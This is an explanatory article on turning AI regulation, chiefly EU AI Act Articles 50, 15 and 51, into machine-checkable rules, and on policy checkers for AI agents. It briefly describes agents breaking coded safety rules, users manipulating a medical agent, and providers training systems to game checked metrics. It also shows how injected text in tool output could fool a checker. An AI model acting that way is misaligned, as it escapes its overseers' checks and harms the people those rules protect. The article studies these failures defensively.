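# Turning AI Regulation into Machine-Checkable Rules: Ambiguity, Unstated Exceptions and Human Review

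## What a machine needs before it can check a legal rule

Formalising regulation means rewriting legal rules from ordinary language in a language with exact syntax and meaning, so that a computer can apply them. The idea dates back to the 1950s, and people have since tried it on citizenship, tax and traffic law, but its use on AI regulation is recent. The goal is a machine-checkable rule, a formal rule that a program can apply to recorded facts to return a verdict such as "complied" or "violated". The person or program that writes the formal version is the encoder.

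One sentence in Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, is a fair example of the work involved. It requires providers, roughly the companies that develop an AI system or market it under their own name, to design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI system, "unless this is obvious" to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, on ai-act-law.eu, reproduces the article. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission.

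Suppose a compliance program receives Article 50(1) together with the logs of a customer-service chatbot. The logs don't identify the provider. They may show that every chat opens with "Hi, I'm Ava, your virtual assistant", but the article doesn't list the phrases that count as informing someone, and a customer could take "virtual assistant" for a human's job title. Whether it was obvious anyway that Ava is an AI depends on what a hypothetical careful person would have noticed, which the logs don't record. A language model could read everything and offer an opinion, but that would be one more interpretation, with no fixed rule behind it that a second party could inspect and rerun.

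### The parts of a checkable norm

Before a program can check a legal rule, somebody has to specify who must follow it, when it applies, what it requires or forbids, what exceptions lift it, the deadline for acting, and what records count as evidence. These parts are easier to see in a simpler rule, such as the ban on U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits them. *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule as a worked example. The rule is law in Queensland, where the Queensland Government's *Traffic lights, U-turns and overhead lane controls* warns drivers who assume the opposite.

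| Part | U-turn rule | Article 50(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | The driver | The provider |
| Condition | The vehicle is at traffic lights | The system is meant to interact directly with people |
| Act | Must not make a U-turn | Must design the system so that people learn it is AI |
| Exception | A sign permits U-turns | The fact is obvious; or the law authorises the system for fighting crime, unless the public can use it to report crime |
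| Time limit | The moment of the turn | Before the system goes on the market |
| Evidence | Camera footage, a register of signs | Unspecified |

The law firm Sidley already breaks Article 50 down in much this way, with columns for entity, use case, examples, requirement and exemption. An encoder needs more than that. The sentence itself has no deadline, so the one in the table comes from a page of answers by the European Commission. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, breaks "interactive AI system" into four conditions, and applying just one of them requires the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) and a set of Commission guidelines. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* points out that the duty falls on providers alone, though deployers, the organisations that put the system to use, may have to cooperate for the notice to work in practice. A company that the rule does not bind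 may therefore hold evidence about the provider's conduct.

### Writing the U-turn rule formally

An encoder starts with atoms, the basic yes-or-no statements from which formal rules are built. The traffic rule needs three: the vehicle is at a traffic light, the driver makes a U-turn, and a sign permits U-turns. Deontic logic, the logic of norms, adds operators to them. Obligation (O) marks what the addressee must do and permission (P) what the addressee may do. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so with ¬ for "not", the formula O ¬UTurn bans the turn. Cristani and colleagues write the whole rule in two lines:

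```
AtTrafficLight ⇒ O ¬UTurn
UTurnSign      ⇒ P UTurn
```

The arrow marks a defeasible rule, whose conclusion holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. In this logic, an applicable permission blocks a ban on the same act unless a stronger obligation overrides the permission.

If a driver makes a U-turn at a traffic light with no sign allowing it, the program has the atoms AtTrafficLight and UTurn, the first line yields the ban, and the verdict is "violated". If the record also contains UTurnSign, the second line blocks the ban and the verdict is "complied". A U-turn at a junction without lights triggers neither line, and the program should report that the rule does not apply, which is different from finding that the driver complied. Victoria's road rules, on the legal database AustLII, reverse the default at such junctions and let drivers make a U-turn unless a sign forbids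 it. A program without that rule has no basis for a verdict on this driver.

Drafters themselves sometimes state a rule in one line and its exception in the next. In New South Wales, one subrule of the *Road Rules 2014* (AustLII, 2014) bars right turns and U-turns wherever a no-right-turn sign stands. The next subrule begins "However, a driver may" and allows the U-turn where another sign permits it.

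The Victorian rule also carries a note referring readers to a separate dictionary for the meaning of "intersection" and "traffic lights". Such dictionary entries are definitional rules, which settle what counts as a traffic light, for example, and which nobody can violate. Conduct rules govern what people must, may or must not do. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a practical reason for keeping the two apart. If the encoder writes the classification into each conduct rule, a change in the definition means editing every rule that mentions the category. The AI Act has a long list of defined terms, so encoding it this way would soon require a lot of extra editing.

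Two sorts of unclear wording remain, and they need different treatment. "At" is vague: it has one sense but no sharp boundary. A driver two metres from the lights is at them and a driver two hundred metres away is not, but ordinary English sets no cut-off distance between them. "Unless" is ambiguous: it has distinct readings. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) describes two, taken from the American lawyer Layman Allen. On the narrow reading, the rule bans the turn where there is no sign and does not cover places that have one. On the wide reading, it also permits the turn where there is a sign. The difference matters if another rule, such as one on bus lanes, forbids the same turn. Cristani and colleagues adopt the wide reading by writing an express permission in their second line, which is sensible, though the wording of the rule does not require it.

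### From text to verdict

A machine reaches a verdict by applying a formal rule to a set of facts. The rule must first be translated from the source text, and the facts must be recorded from events in the world. Each of these three steps can introduce a different kind of error.

The typical error in translating legal text into a machine-checkable rule is a formula that runs without errors but means something different from the text. Wiles had the language model GPT-4 encode a requirement that a satellite stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station would count as zero kilometres away. Wiles accepted the code at the time and found the mistake only when preparing the paper.

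Errors enter the facts when somebody sorts events into the rule's categories. Wiles observes that tax software rarely miscalculates, and that illegal results come mostly from manipulating how real transactions become accounting entries. An honest encoder can introduce a similar distortion without noticing. In the experiment by Cristani and colleagues, participants encoded a story in which a man buys arsenic and poisons his abusive brother. One of the supporting rules derives the atom "premeditation", which in Italian law raises the penalty for homicide to life imprisonment, directly from the purchase and the poisoning. A court would want to hear argument on whether the killing was premeditated, but the program received it as settled.

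The last step, from rule and facts to verdict, can fail because of a software bug or the way the software handles missing facts. Many rule engines treat anything missing from the record as false, so they return "violated" if the camera missed the permitting sign. Still, this is the only step for which mathematics offers a guarantee. A solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. To check whether the driver broke the rule, a user gives the solver the formal rule, the recorded facts and the claim that no violation occurred. If these cannot all be true, the rule and the facts together prove the violation.

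A formal proof cannot show that a formal rule means the same as the prose it came from, because a proof relates formulas only to other formulas. Proving that a formula means the same as Article 50(1) would first require a formula stating what Article 50(1) means, and that formula would need the same justification. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) compared a formalised statute to a set of mathematical axioms, because mathematicians derive theorems from axioms rigorously but have no equally rigorous way to justify the axioms.

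The last requirement is a judgement that the formal rule is faithful to the meaning of the source text, which correct syntax does not establish. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) shows an early machine draft of an Australian telecommunications code in which a supplier *must* close a complaint once the consumer consents. Under the code, the supplier *may* close it, but the formula is well formed and a solver would accept it. Cristani and colleagues look for such errors by having the encoder decide test cases by hand and comparing the answers with the program's. A mismatch shows that something needs review, but a match is weaker evidence, because an encoder who misread the statute will misjudge the test cases in the same way. A rule can also be faithful to the best current reading of the EU AI Act and still turn out wrong, because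 only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the British standards body BSI reminds providers in *EU AI Act Article 50 Transparency Obligations* (2026).

### From Allen to rules as code

Allen (1957) observed in *Symbolic Logic* that much litigation over statutes, contracts and wills arises because the drafter failed to state the meaning clearly. Allen's modest remedy was for drafters to keep writing in English but lay out each provision as numbered conditions above a line and consequences below it, with distinct symbols for the different senses of "if" and "or".

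The best-known demonstration concerns a section of the Uniform Sales Act, an American model law, under which a seller may cancel a sale if the goods are undelivered, the buyer has defaulted in one of several ways, and the seller gives notice. Allen asked whether each condition is required or whether a seller could cancel without it on some other ground. For example, could a seller cancel without giving notice? With three conditions and two answers for each, the section has eight readings. Allen thought neighbouring sections made one reading the most reasonable, but a court would have had to work that out. Allen kept a plain lower-case "or" for drafters who wanted to be ambiguous on purpose. Ma and Wilson think Allen missed a distinction. They argue that uncertainty about sentence structure is often accidental, while uncertainty about what words mean is often deliberate, and that symbols help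 mainly with the accidental kind.

Sergot and colleagues moved from notation to a running program by translating a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a logic-based programming language, as rules of the form "A if B and C". To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards from that conclusion to conditions such as his date of birth, and prompts the user for any missing facts. It leaves vague terms like "good character" in the answer as conditions, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character".

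The researchers translated the Act by trial and error. After encoding the first two subsections, they found in the third that the conclusion "x is a British citizen" was not detailed enough, because later provisions depend on the date and the section under which someone acquired citizenship. The Act did not state the date, so they supplied one. The Act also treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as the child of a qualifying parent unless the contrary is shown. In Prolog, "not" means "could not be proved". When the parents were unknown, the obvious encoding failed to prove that either qualified, concluded that neither did, and denied the child citizenship, which is the opposite of what the Act intends. Eventually, the program had to get such negative facts from the user.

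Sergot and colleagues found fewer ambiguities than they had expected, but they had chosen a favourable statute. It was nearly self-contained, no court had yet interpreted it, and its vague terms appeared only at the lowest level of detail. In Article 50(1), by contrast, whether the duty exists depends on the vague word "obvious".

Governments took up the idea under the name "rules as code". *Cracking the Code*, an OECD working paper (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), describes it as governments issuing an official version of their rules in a form computers can process. New Zealand and France ran early programmes, and the OECD's public-sector innovation unit also lists trials in Australia, Canada, Germany and Jersey on its page for the paper. COHUBICOL, a European research project on computational law, finds no settled consensus on what the term covers, and people still dispute whether law should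 be code at all. Cost has also held the work back. Horner and colleagues report, on anecdotal evidence from large projects, that an experienced encoder manages four to five pages a day.

### Who wants checkable AI rules

People who must apply the AI Act repeatedly want its provisions in a formal language, though the Act doesn't require this. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026. Offices in many countries now have to treat like cases alike. Auditors and certification bodies have a similar interest, since a formal rule lets two of them start from the same evidence and trace any disagreement to a particular atom or exception. Both groups will also have to update their encoded rules when the law changes. The law firm Cobalt notes that a regulation amending the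 AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the transparency duties began to apply.

The need is more immediate for firms that deploy AI agents, systems that act through software tools on a user's behalf, because a check has to happen before the agent deletes the file or sends the data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, recommends treating the model as untrusted and placing a separate component between it and the outside world to allow or refuse each action under a formal policy. But users and administrators express what they want in ordinary language, and the paper lists translating this into a formal policy as an open problem. It adds that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what they intended. Wiles sees an advantage in the same arrangement, because nobody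 needs to understand how an AI system reasons to state what it must, may and must not do, and then check whether it complied.

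## Choosing which provisions can be checked, and by what evidence

Before writing any formulas, an encoder has to decide which provisions belong in the program, based on where the truth values of their atoms would come from. If existing records settle every atom, a program can decide the provision alone. If only one or two atoms need human judgement, a person can supply those and the program can do the rest. Some provisions are almost entirely judgement. A formula adds nothing to these, so the encoder should leave them to people.

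The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems include some provisions that a program can check and others that need human judgment. High-risk systems are those meant for listed sensitive uses, such as education and law enforcement, and those in certain regulated products, such as MRI scanners. Article 15(3) requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics, and a program can check that these entries exist. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which a person has to judge. Article 9(5) requires the risk that remains after all safety measures to be acceptable. A formula for this would contain only one condition, "the remaining risk is acceptable", and its output would simply be the reviewer's own judgment.

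Some provisions need to be split because a program can check only part of them. Article 19 requires providers to keep a high-risk system's logs for a period appropriate to its purpose, and for at least six months. A program can prove a violation if the logs are kept for only five months, but it can't prove compliance if they are kept for seven, because seven months may be too short for that particular system. If an encoder writes only the six-month test and lets the program return "complied", the requirement for an appropriate period is lost. The program should instead report that the provider met the minimum and that the question of the appropriate period is still open.

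### Why legal terms stay open

Replacing a vague word like "appropriate" with a number can make a rule more precise, but it can't settle every case. In the essay "Verifiability" (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined an animal that looks and behaves like a cat and then grows to a gigantic size. The meaning of "cat" doesn't settle what to call it. Waismann used the term "open texture" for this possibility that unforeseen cases will arise that a general term's meaning doesn't settle. More precise rules can't remove open texture, because nobody can list every possible case in advance. In the U-turn rule, a cut-off of ten metres would settle what "at traffic lights" means for distance, but not whether the rule covers a portable signal on the back of a roadworks lorry.

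The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a child's electric toy car is one. Hart argued that the lawmakers had not foreseen the toy and had never decided whether quiet in the park matters more than the pleasure of the children who would drive it, so whoever decides the case has to make that choice. He also thought that rules have a core of plain cases. A program can safely handle those as long as it passes the others to a person.

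Such a case arose before the AI Act became law. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use, but then large language models arrived, which have no single use. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, records that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

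Lawmakers also choose vague terms on purpose. EU product-safety laws set only "essential requirements", which state the result to achieve and leave the technical means to standards, so that the law doesn't go out of date as technology changes. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, trace the wording of Article 15 of the AI Act to this practice. Under the Commission's guide to product rules, the wording must still be precise enough for authorities to assess compliance even when no standard exists. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that Article 15 meets this condition, because the right level of accuracy depends heavily on where and how people use a system.

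Someone who encodes "appropriate" as "at least 95%" is making a decision that the legislator deliberately left to someone else. That may be reasonable inside a company, as long as the formal rule is labeled with the name of the person who chose the number.

### How many rules a program could test

Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) give some figures in *Executable Governance for AI* on how much of a policy text can be checked. They built a pipeline called Policy→Tests and ran it on Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, two parts of a voluntary risk framework from the American standards institute NIST, Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard, and the privacy rule under HIPAA, the American health-data law.

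The pipeline first cuts each document into paragraphs. Simple filters then pick out sentences that probably state a duty by looking for words like "must", deadlines and named actors. A language model turns each of these sentences into one or more atomic rules with fixed fields for the actor, hazard, conditions, exceptions, requirement and evidence. A second model call looks for gaps, such as an empty scope, and a third repairs them with minimal edits. Optional checks follow, including a solver that searches for cases where one rule requires what another forbids. The pipeline then merges duplicates. Finally, a model classifies each rule by whether an objective pass-or-fail test exists and what kind of evidence it would use.

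| Source | Unique rules | Tagged testable | Testable from the system's inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 rules |
| NIST framework | 117 | 43.6% | 7 rules |
| Microsoft standard | 140 | 75.0% | 7 rules |
| HIPAA privacy rule | 77 | 85.7% | 31 rules |

The order fits how the sources are drafted. The HIPAA rule lists particular disclosures and the circumstances that allow them, while Articles 8 to 15 mostly describe outcomes. The 33.3% covers only these eight of the AI Act's 113 articles, which are among the most open-ended, so it is not a rate for the whole Act. Datla and colleagues also report an overall rate of 58.8% for 427 rules, including 42 from a fifth source that their breakdown omits.

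For someone encoding the rules, the last column may matter more than the percentages. None of the 17 testable rules from the AI Act can be tested by prompting the system and reading its answers. The evidence is in logs, settings and documents that only the provider holds.

Datla and colleagues checked the quality of the extracted rules by having two people annotate each passage independently, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The annotators first calibrated on 30 items and were later given hidden repeat items to check whether their standards had drifted. On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.83 on whether a passage contains a rule and 0.76 on whether the rule is testable. They agreed less on whom a rule binds (0.63) and what harm it addresses (0.64). The rule counts behind these figures match the pipeline's output exactly for every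 source, so it is unclear how independently of the pipeline the annotators worked.

The pipeline's rules match the human answers less closely than the paper's abstract, which describes a close match, would suggest. For the AI Act, the pipeline produced at least one rule for 55% of the passages where humans had found one. Coverage for the other sources ran from 71% to 76%. The content of the rules agreed much less. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity to the human version across the fields was 0.24 for the AI Act and at most 0.30 for the other sources. For the evidence field alone, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.36. Datla and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines missed and spurious passages, of 0.79 for the AI Act. This looks doubtful, because coverage of 0.55 should cap the score at about 0.71.

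In a separate comparison, GPT-5 mini produced better fields than the older GPT-4o mini, and the judging and repair steps helped both models on average. Even the best combination reached a similarity of only 0.39.

The testability percentages are open to doubt because a language model assigned the tags. Datla and colleagues report the tags' accuracy against human labels, but in all four rows that score is identical to the coverage score, including the margin of error. Two different measurements are unlikely to match four times, so the accuracy score gives no independent reason to trust the tags. The ranking of the four sources is still plausible, but the exact percentages depend on one model's classification of which rules can be tested, and nobody built the tests to check it.

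The exception is a small trial in which Datla and colleagues turned three HIPAA rules into output filters for an assistant. On 60 prompts, two thirds of them worded to hide or combine forbidden requests, the violation rate fell from 34% to 5%, as judged by a language model. This is encouraging for rules of this type, but the three came from the most testable document in the set.

### Article 15: an appropriate level of accuracy

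A formal version of the duty in Article 15(1) is short:

```
HighRiskSystem ⇒ O AccuracyAppropriate
```

Only the atom on the right is hard to encode. An encoder can leave it for a person to fill in, define it numerically, or tie it to a technical standard.

```
Judgement:  a named reviewer enters AccuracyAppropriate, with reasons
Numbers:    Recall ≥ 0.95 and Precision ≥ 0.20 ⇒ AccuracyAppropriate
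Standard:   ConformsToStandard ⇒ AccuracyAppropriate
```

When a human reviewer supplies the value of an atom, the formal rule stays faithful to the text. The record shows who decided and why, and an auditor can dispute that one entry without disputing the rest of the rule. But the program checks very little itself. Two reviewers may reach different answers about similar systems, and each retraining outdates the old entry, because Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the system's life.

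A numeric proxy can be checked automatically, and a second party can rerun the check, but someone has to settle a question that the law leaves open to choose each number. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show this with software that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of moles. The share of correct answers, which is what "accuracy" means in machine learning, is a poor metric here. If two moles in a thousand are cancerous, a program that always answers "no cancer" is right 99.8% of the time but finds no cancers. The Commission also told the standards bodies that "accuracy" in the AI Act means the ability to perform the intended task, not the statistical measure. The invented thresholds above therefore use recall, the share of cancers that the software finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that turn out to be cancer.

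That still leaves several decisions. Someone has to decide how many needless biopsies are worth one extra cancer found, and the ratio between 0.95 and 0.20 implies an answer even if nobody considered the question. Someone also has to choose the test images. A set can have the right proportions of women and of dark-skinned patients and still contain almost no dark-skinned women, in which case the score doesn't show how well the software works for them. With a small set, the score is also uncertain. If the software finds 95 of 100 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from roughly 0.89 to 0.98, so the program needs a rule for results whose interval includes the threshold. The threshold also depends on the use, so the same model could pass in one clinic and fail in another. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that software replacing a dermatologist's check-up should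 beat dermatologists, while software that supplements a family doctor's visit may be acceptable at a lower level.

Providers may also train systems specifically to score well on the metric being checked. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that a system which fulfils a specification counts as compliant under the AI Act, regardless of how adapting it to the specification changed its other behaviour.

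Tying the atom to a standard moves these decisions to a body with the authority to make them. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. Under the AI Act, a system that conforms to such a standard has a presumption of conformity. Contrary evidence can defeat that presumption, so the defeasible arrow fits the rule well. Following the standard is voluntary, so a system that doesn't follow it hasn't necessarily broken the law. An encoder who reverses the rule, treating departure from the standard as a breach, will report violations that don't exist.

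The accuracy requirement in Article 15 has no harmonised standard yet, and the relevant one, prEN 18229-2, is still a draft. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026 and the rest are still in development. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* identifies the first as EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management. The delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. If the standards never arrive, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" in their place. People outside the committees may struggle to follow the drafting, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more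 open about it (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Even the finished standard may not contain a threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to select, measure and document metrics, but to let providers, and finally the enforcement authorities, decide what level is acceptable. `ConformsToStandard` would then break down into further atoms, at least one of which would again require human judgement.

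A mixture of the three seems the most defensible for now. Providers must already document and justify their metrics and declare accuracy levels in the instructions. A program can check that these declared figures, for which the provider is legally responsible, exist and that current measurements have not dropped below them. A person decides whether the declared level was appropriate given the system's purpose and the state of the art, the criteria that *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) draws from the article.

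### Article 51: counting to 10^25

Article 51 appears to need none of this. It concerns general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a class with extra duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs there if the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, meaning basic arithmetic steps on numbers. That translates directly:

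```
TrainingCompute > 10^25 ⇒ PresumedSystemicRisk
```

The threshold is exact, but what counts as "training" is open to interpretation. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the law, gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models build on this and count computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Whoever encodes the rule has to decide whether each job on the cluster meets that test. The main training run counts. An abandoned run probably doesn't, unless engineers started the final model from its weights. Runs that only measure the model probably don't either, but if its developers later train on the answers from those runs, the answers become training data. Each of these decisions needs its own atom and a person who can trace what happened to the job's output.

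The guidelines let a provider estimate training compute from hardware use or from the model's architecture, provided that the estimate is accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement. Suppose a company trains a model on 3,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations per second. At full speed the chips would perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations, but in real training they run well below that speed. If they averaged 40% of it, the total would be 1.04 × 10^25 and the presumption would apply, whereas at 35% the total would be 0.91 × 10^25 and the presumption would not apply.

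Given the 30% margin, a reported estimate E is compatible with true values from 0.7E to 1.3E. The model is therefore certainly above the 10^25 threshold if the estimate is above 1.43 × 10^25, and certainly below it if the estimate is below 0.77 × 10^25. Between those values, whether the atom is true depends on the quality of the estimate. A careful encoder would have the program flag estimates in that range for review, which the bare formula does not do.

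The company running the check may also lack the figures it needs. Under the guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. The original developer may never have published how much computation the training took.

The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. When the computation is below the threshold, a program should therefore return "no presumption" rather than "no systemic risk", because the computation alone can't establish that the model poses no such risk.

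### Where the truth values come from

Even an atom with a settled meaning needs a source of evidence. Policy→Tests uses a fixed list of eight sources, including logs, configuration files, access records and signed statements. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods for verifying compliance with the AI Act into controls, which examine safeguards and documentation, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. It classes the notice required by Article 50(1) as a control, since an assessor checks whether users receive clear information. In practice, the evidence for most atoms comes from one of four sources.

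| Source | Example atom | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The chat opened with the AI notice | The app writes logs and the phone line doesn't |
| Configuration | The retention setting is at least 180 days | A separate clean-up job deletes files earlier |
| Attestation | The reviewer judged the accuracy appropriate | The signature refers to last year's model |
| Model-based label | The message contains personal data | The model misses cases and raises false alarms |

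Logs and configuration are easy to read, but they show only what the engineers decided to record. Attestation, where a named person signs a statement, can cover almost anything, including the judgements that Article 15 requires. It is only as reliable as the signatory's knowledge, so the record should include the model version and the date.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on checks for AI agents, separates properties that a program can read directly from the data from those that only a fallible judge can evaluate, such as "contains personal information". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly argues that the meaning of "sensitive" and "harmful" depends on context and that formal policy languages can't express it.

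When a rule concerns rare events, most of a labeller's alarms can be false even if the labeller is usually right. Suppose one message in a hundred contains personal data, and the labeller is right 95% of the time on messages with and without it. In 10,000 messages, it will catch 95 of the 100 real cases and raise 495 false alarms among the other 9,900, so only about one alarm in six is correct. A solver that applies the rule to these labels can't detect the errors, because its reasoning starts from the labels as given facts.

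*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a checker that sits outside an AI agent and blocks forbidden actions before they run. Its atoms come from facts about three things: events, such as a tool call; provenance, meaning which earlier events may have influenced a later one; and the organisation, such as who holds which role or which files are confidential. One rule blocks an outgoing email if it depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file, without asking a model whether the email looks suspicious. A policy uses a classifier only if its author deliberately adds one. Palumbo and colleagues state that all of this depends on the facts faithfully describing what happened.

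Like many rule engines, FORGE treats any fact it can't establish as false. If the missing fact is an approval, the system blocks a legitimate action and somebody complains. Under the email rule, a missing fact can instead let a violation through. If nobody marked a secret file as confidential, the atom for "carries a secret" is false and the email goes out unnoticed. An encoder should therefore check what the program does when the evidence for each atom is missing, and require better evidence wherever the program would permit the action.

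Evidence also needs protection from the party being checked. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a checker whose rules are small programs in the proof language Lean, does not accept text inside a tool's output as evidence. Otherwise, a refund could pass the check because a web page or email the agent read contained the sentence "the customer has approved this refund". In its shop example, the checker instead compares the order's owner with the logged-in customer.

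### An 88-rule policy for a medical agent

Policies for AI agents raise the same sorting problem on a smaller scale, and two research teams have worked on the same policy for a medical agent. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, began by reading 80 benchmarks that claim to measure whether agents behave safely. They found no stated safety rule in 61% of them. Another 24% gave only general goals, such as telling the agent to refuse anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only 9% had rules that an observer could verify from the agent's actions.

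For a closer look, Hong and colleagues took two benchmarks with usable rules, one for an airline's customer service and one for an in-car assistant. They added a third, for an agent that works with electronic medical records, which had no safety policy, so they had GPT-5.2 draft 50 rules. An automated hazard analysis produced 5,138 more candidates, which they sampled and condensed into another 38, giving 88 plausible rules that were not written by a hospital.

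Hong and colleagues then sorted the rules by hand. They set aside 31 that stated background information, concerned the wider system, or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Of the remaining 57, they judged that ordinary code could enforce 34. They wrote checks for 23 of these, and the benchmark already had a check for one. The other ten needed medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. The rules a team can turn into code therefore depend partly on the expertise available. A pharmacist could supply a table of units, for example, and a program could apply the rule from then on.

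Across the three benchmarks, code could enforce 74% of the rules in scope, nearly always with simple checks, such as comparing the name on a ticket with the customer's name. Only five rules required tracking the order of events or the flow of information. The rules that code could not enforce concerned tone, not making things up, following a conversational procedure, and common sense. One airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest a checkable substitute that blocks compensation until the customer has typed the exact word "compensation". They describe this as a weaker rule. It would block compensation for a passenger who writes only "I want my money back".

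GPT-5 had the full policy in its instructions and still broke at least one of the 23 coded rules in 23% of the medical tasks. Enforcing the rules in code eliminated these violations by construction, and the share of tasks that the agent completed rose from 59% to 67%. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped, since a blocked agent learned which rule it had broken and could try again.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, gave the same 88 rules to an automated pipeline. One language model drafts rules in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon. Cedar's tools check the drafts for syntax errors and contradictions, and another model compares them with the source text. Mondl and colleagues report that the result covers more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded rules, though they don't count how many of the 88 it covers. They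 also replayed recorded runs of the medical agent through Cedar. Among runs that had already passed the hand-written code, Cedar blocked 56% of those with ordinary tasks and 86% of those where a user was trying to manipulate the agent.

Those figures show that the Cedar rules are broader, but they are weak evidence that the rules are right. The ordinary tasks contain no attempts to break the policy, yet Cedar blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record, depending on the setup. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity before a change and to obtain confirmation. The matching counts suggest that both fire on practically every attempted change. That may be correct, because an agent that never asks for confirmation breaks the policy every time. It could also mean that the old recordings come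 from runs in which nobody had a chance to confirm anything. Mondl and colleagues measured coverage but not whether an agent could still do its job under these rules, and they warn that developers switch off policies that are too strict.

The source of the rules also matters for the comparison. Of the 29 rules that blocked something, 15 come from the policy text. The other 14 come from Hong and colleagues' server code, which Mondl and colleagues had a model transcribe to make the comparison fair. Mondl and colleagues labelled each rule with its origin, and any encoder could do the same so that a reviewer can see which checks the written policy supports.

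Cedar checks only tool calls, and better drafting of the rules cannot change that. In seven of the manipulation runs it blocked nothing. In two of them the agent only looked up records, and in the other five it correctly refused the request and made no tool call. But if an agent had told the user in conversation to double a patient's dose, it would also have made no tool call, and Cedar would have passed it too. Rules about neutral tone, medical opinions or invented facts need a checker that reads the messages. So does Article 50(1) if the provider chose to inform people through the chatbot's opening line, because that line would appear in the conversation but not in a tool-call log.

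## Settling what an ambiguous obligation means

An encoder may know where the evidence for every atom will come from and still not know which rule to write, because the sentence has two or more distinct readings. In ordinary language, people often don't notice this, because each reader takes the meaning that seems natural and never learns that a colleague took another. A formal rule can have only one meaning, so the encoder has to choose, and every later verdict depends on that choice. The encoder usually can't leave an ambiguous sentence in the program as an atom for a person to judge, as they could with a vague term, because the sentence's readings contain different conditions or combine the same conditions differently.

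### Where the extra readings come from

Some ambiguities come from a word with several senses. American certification rules for electronic health-record software require it to end a session "after a predetermined time of inactivity". In *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, Massey, Rutledge and colleagues (2014) asked students to search these rules for ambiguities. One student noticed that "time" could mean a time of day, which would require the software to log everybody out after closing time.

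Other ambiguities arise because a word or clause could apply to more than one part of a sentence. The same rules require software that lets a user "electronically record, modify, and retrieve" a patient's vital signs, and "electronically" may apply to all three verbs or only to "record". Similarly, an "unless" clause at the end of a list may qualify the whole list or only the last item. Sentences that mix "and" with "or" raise the same problem.

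Words that point back to something earlier can also mislead. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the Australian Copyright Act, whose list of the owner's exclusive rights refers to "the first-mentioned work". The reader has to work backwards through the subparagraphs to find that this means a literary, dramatic or musical work.

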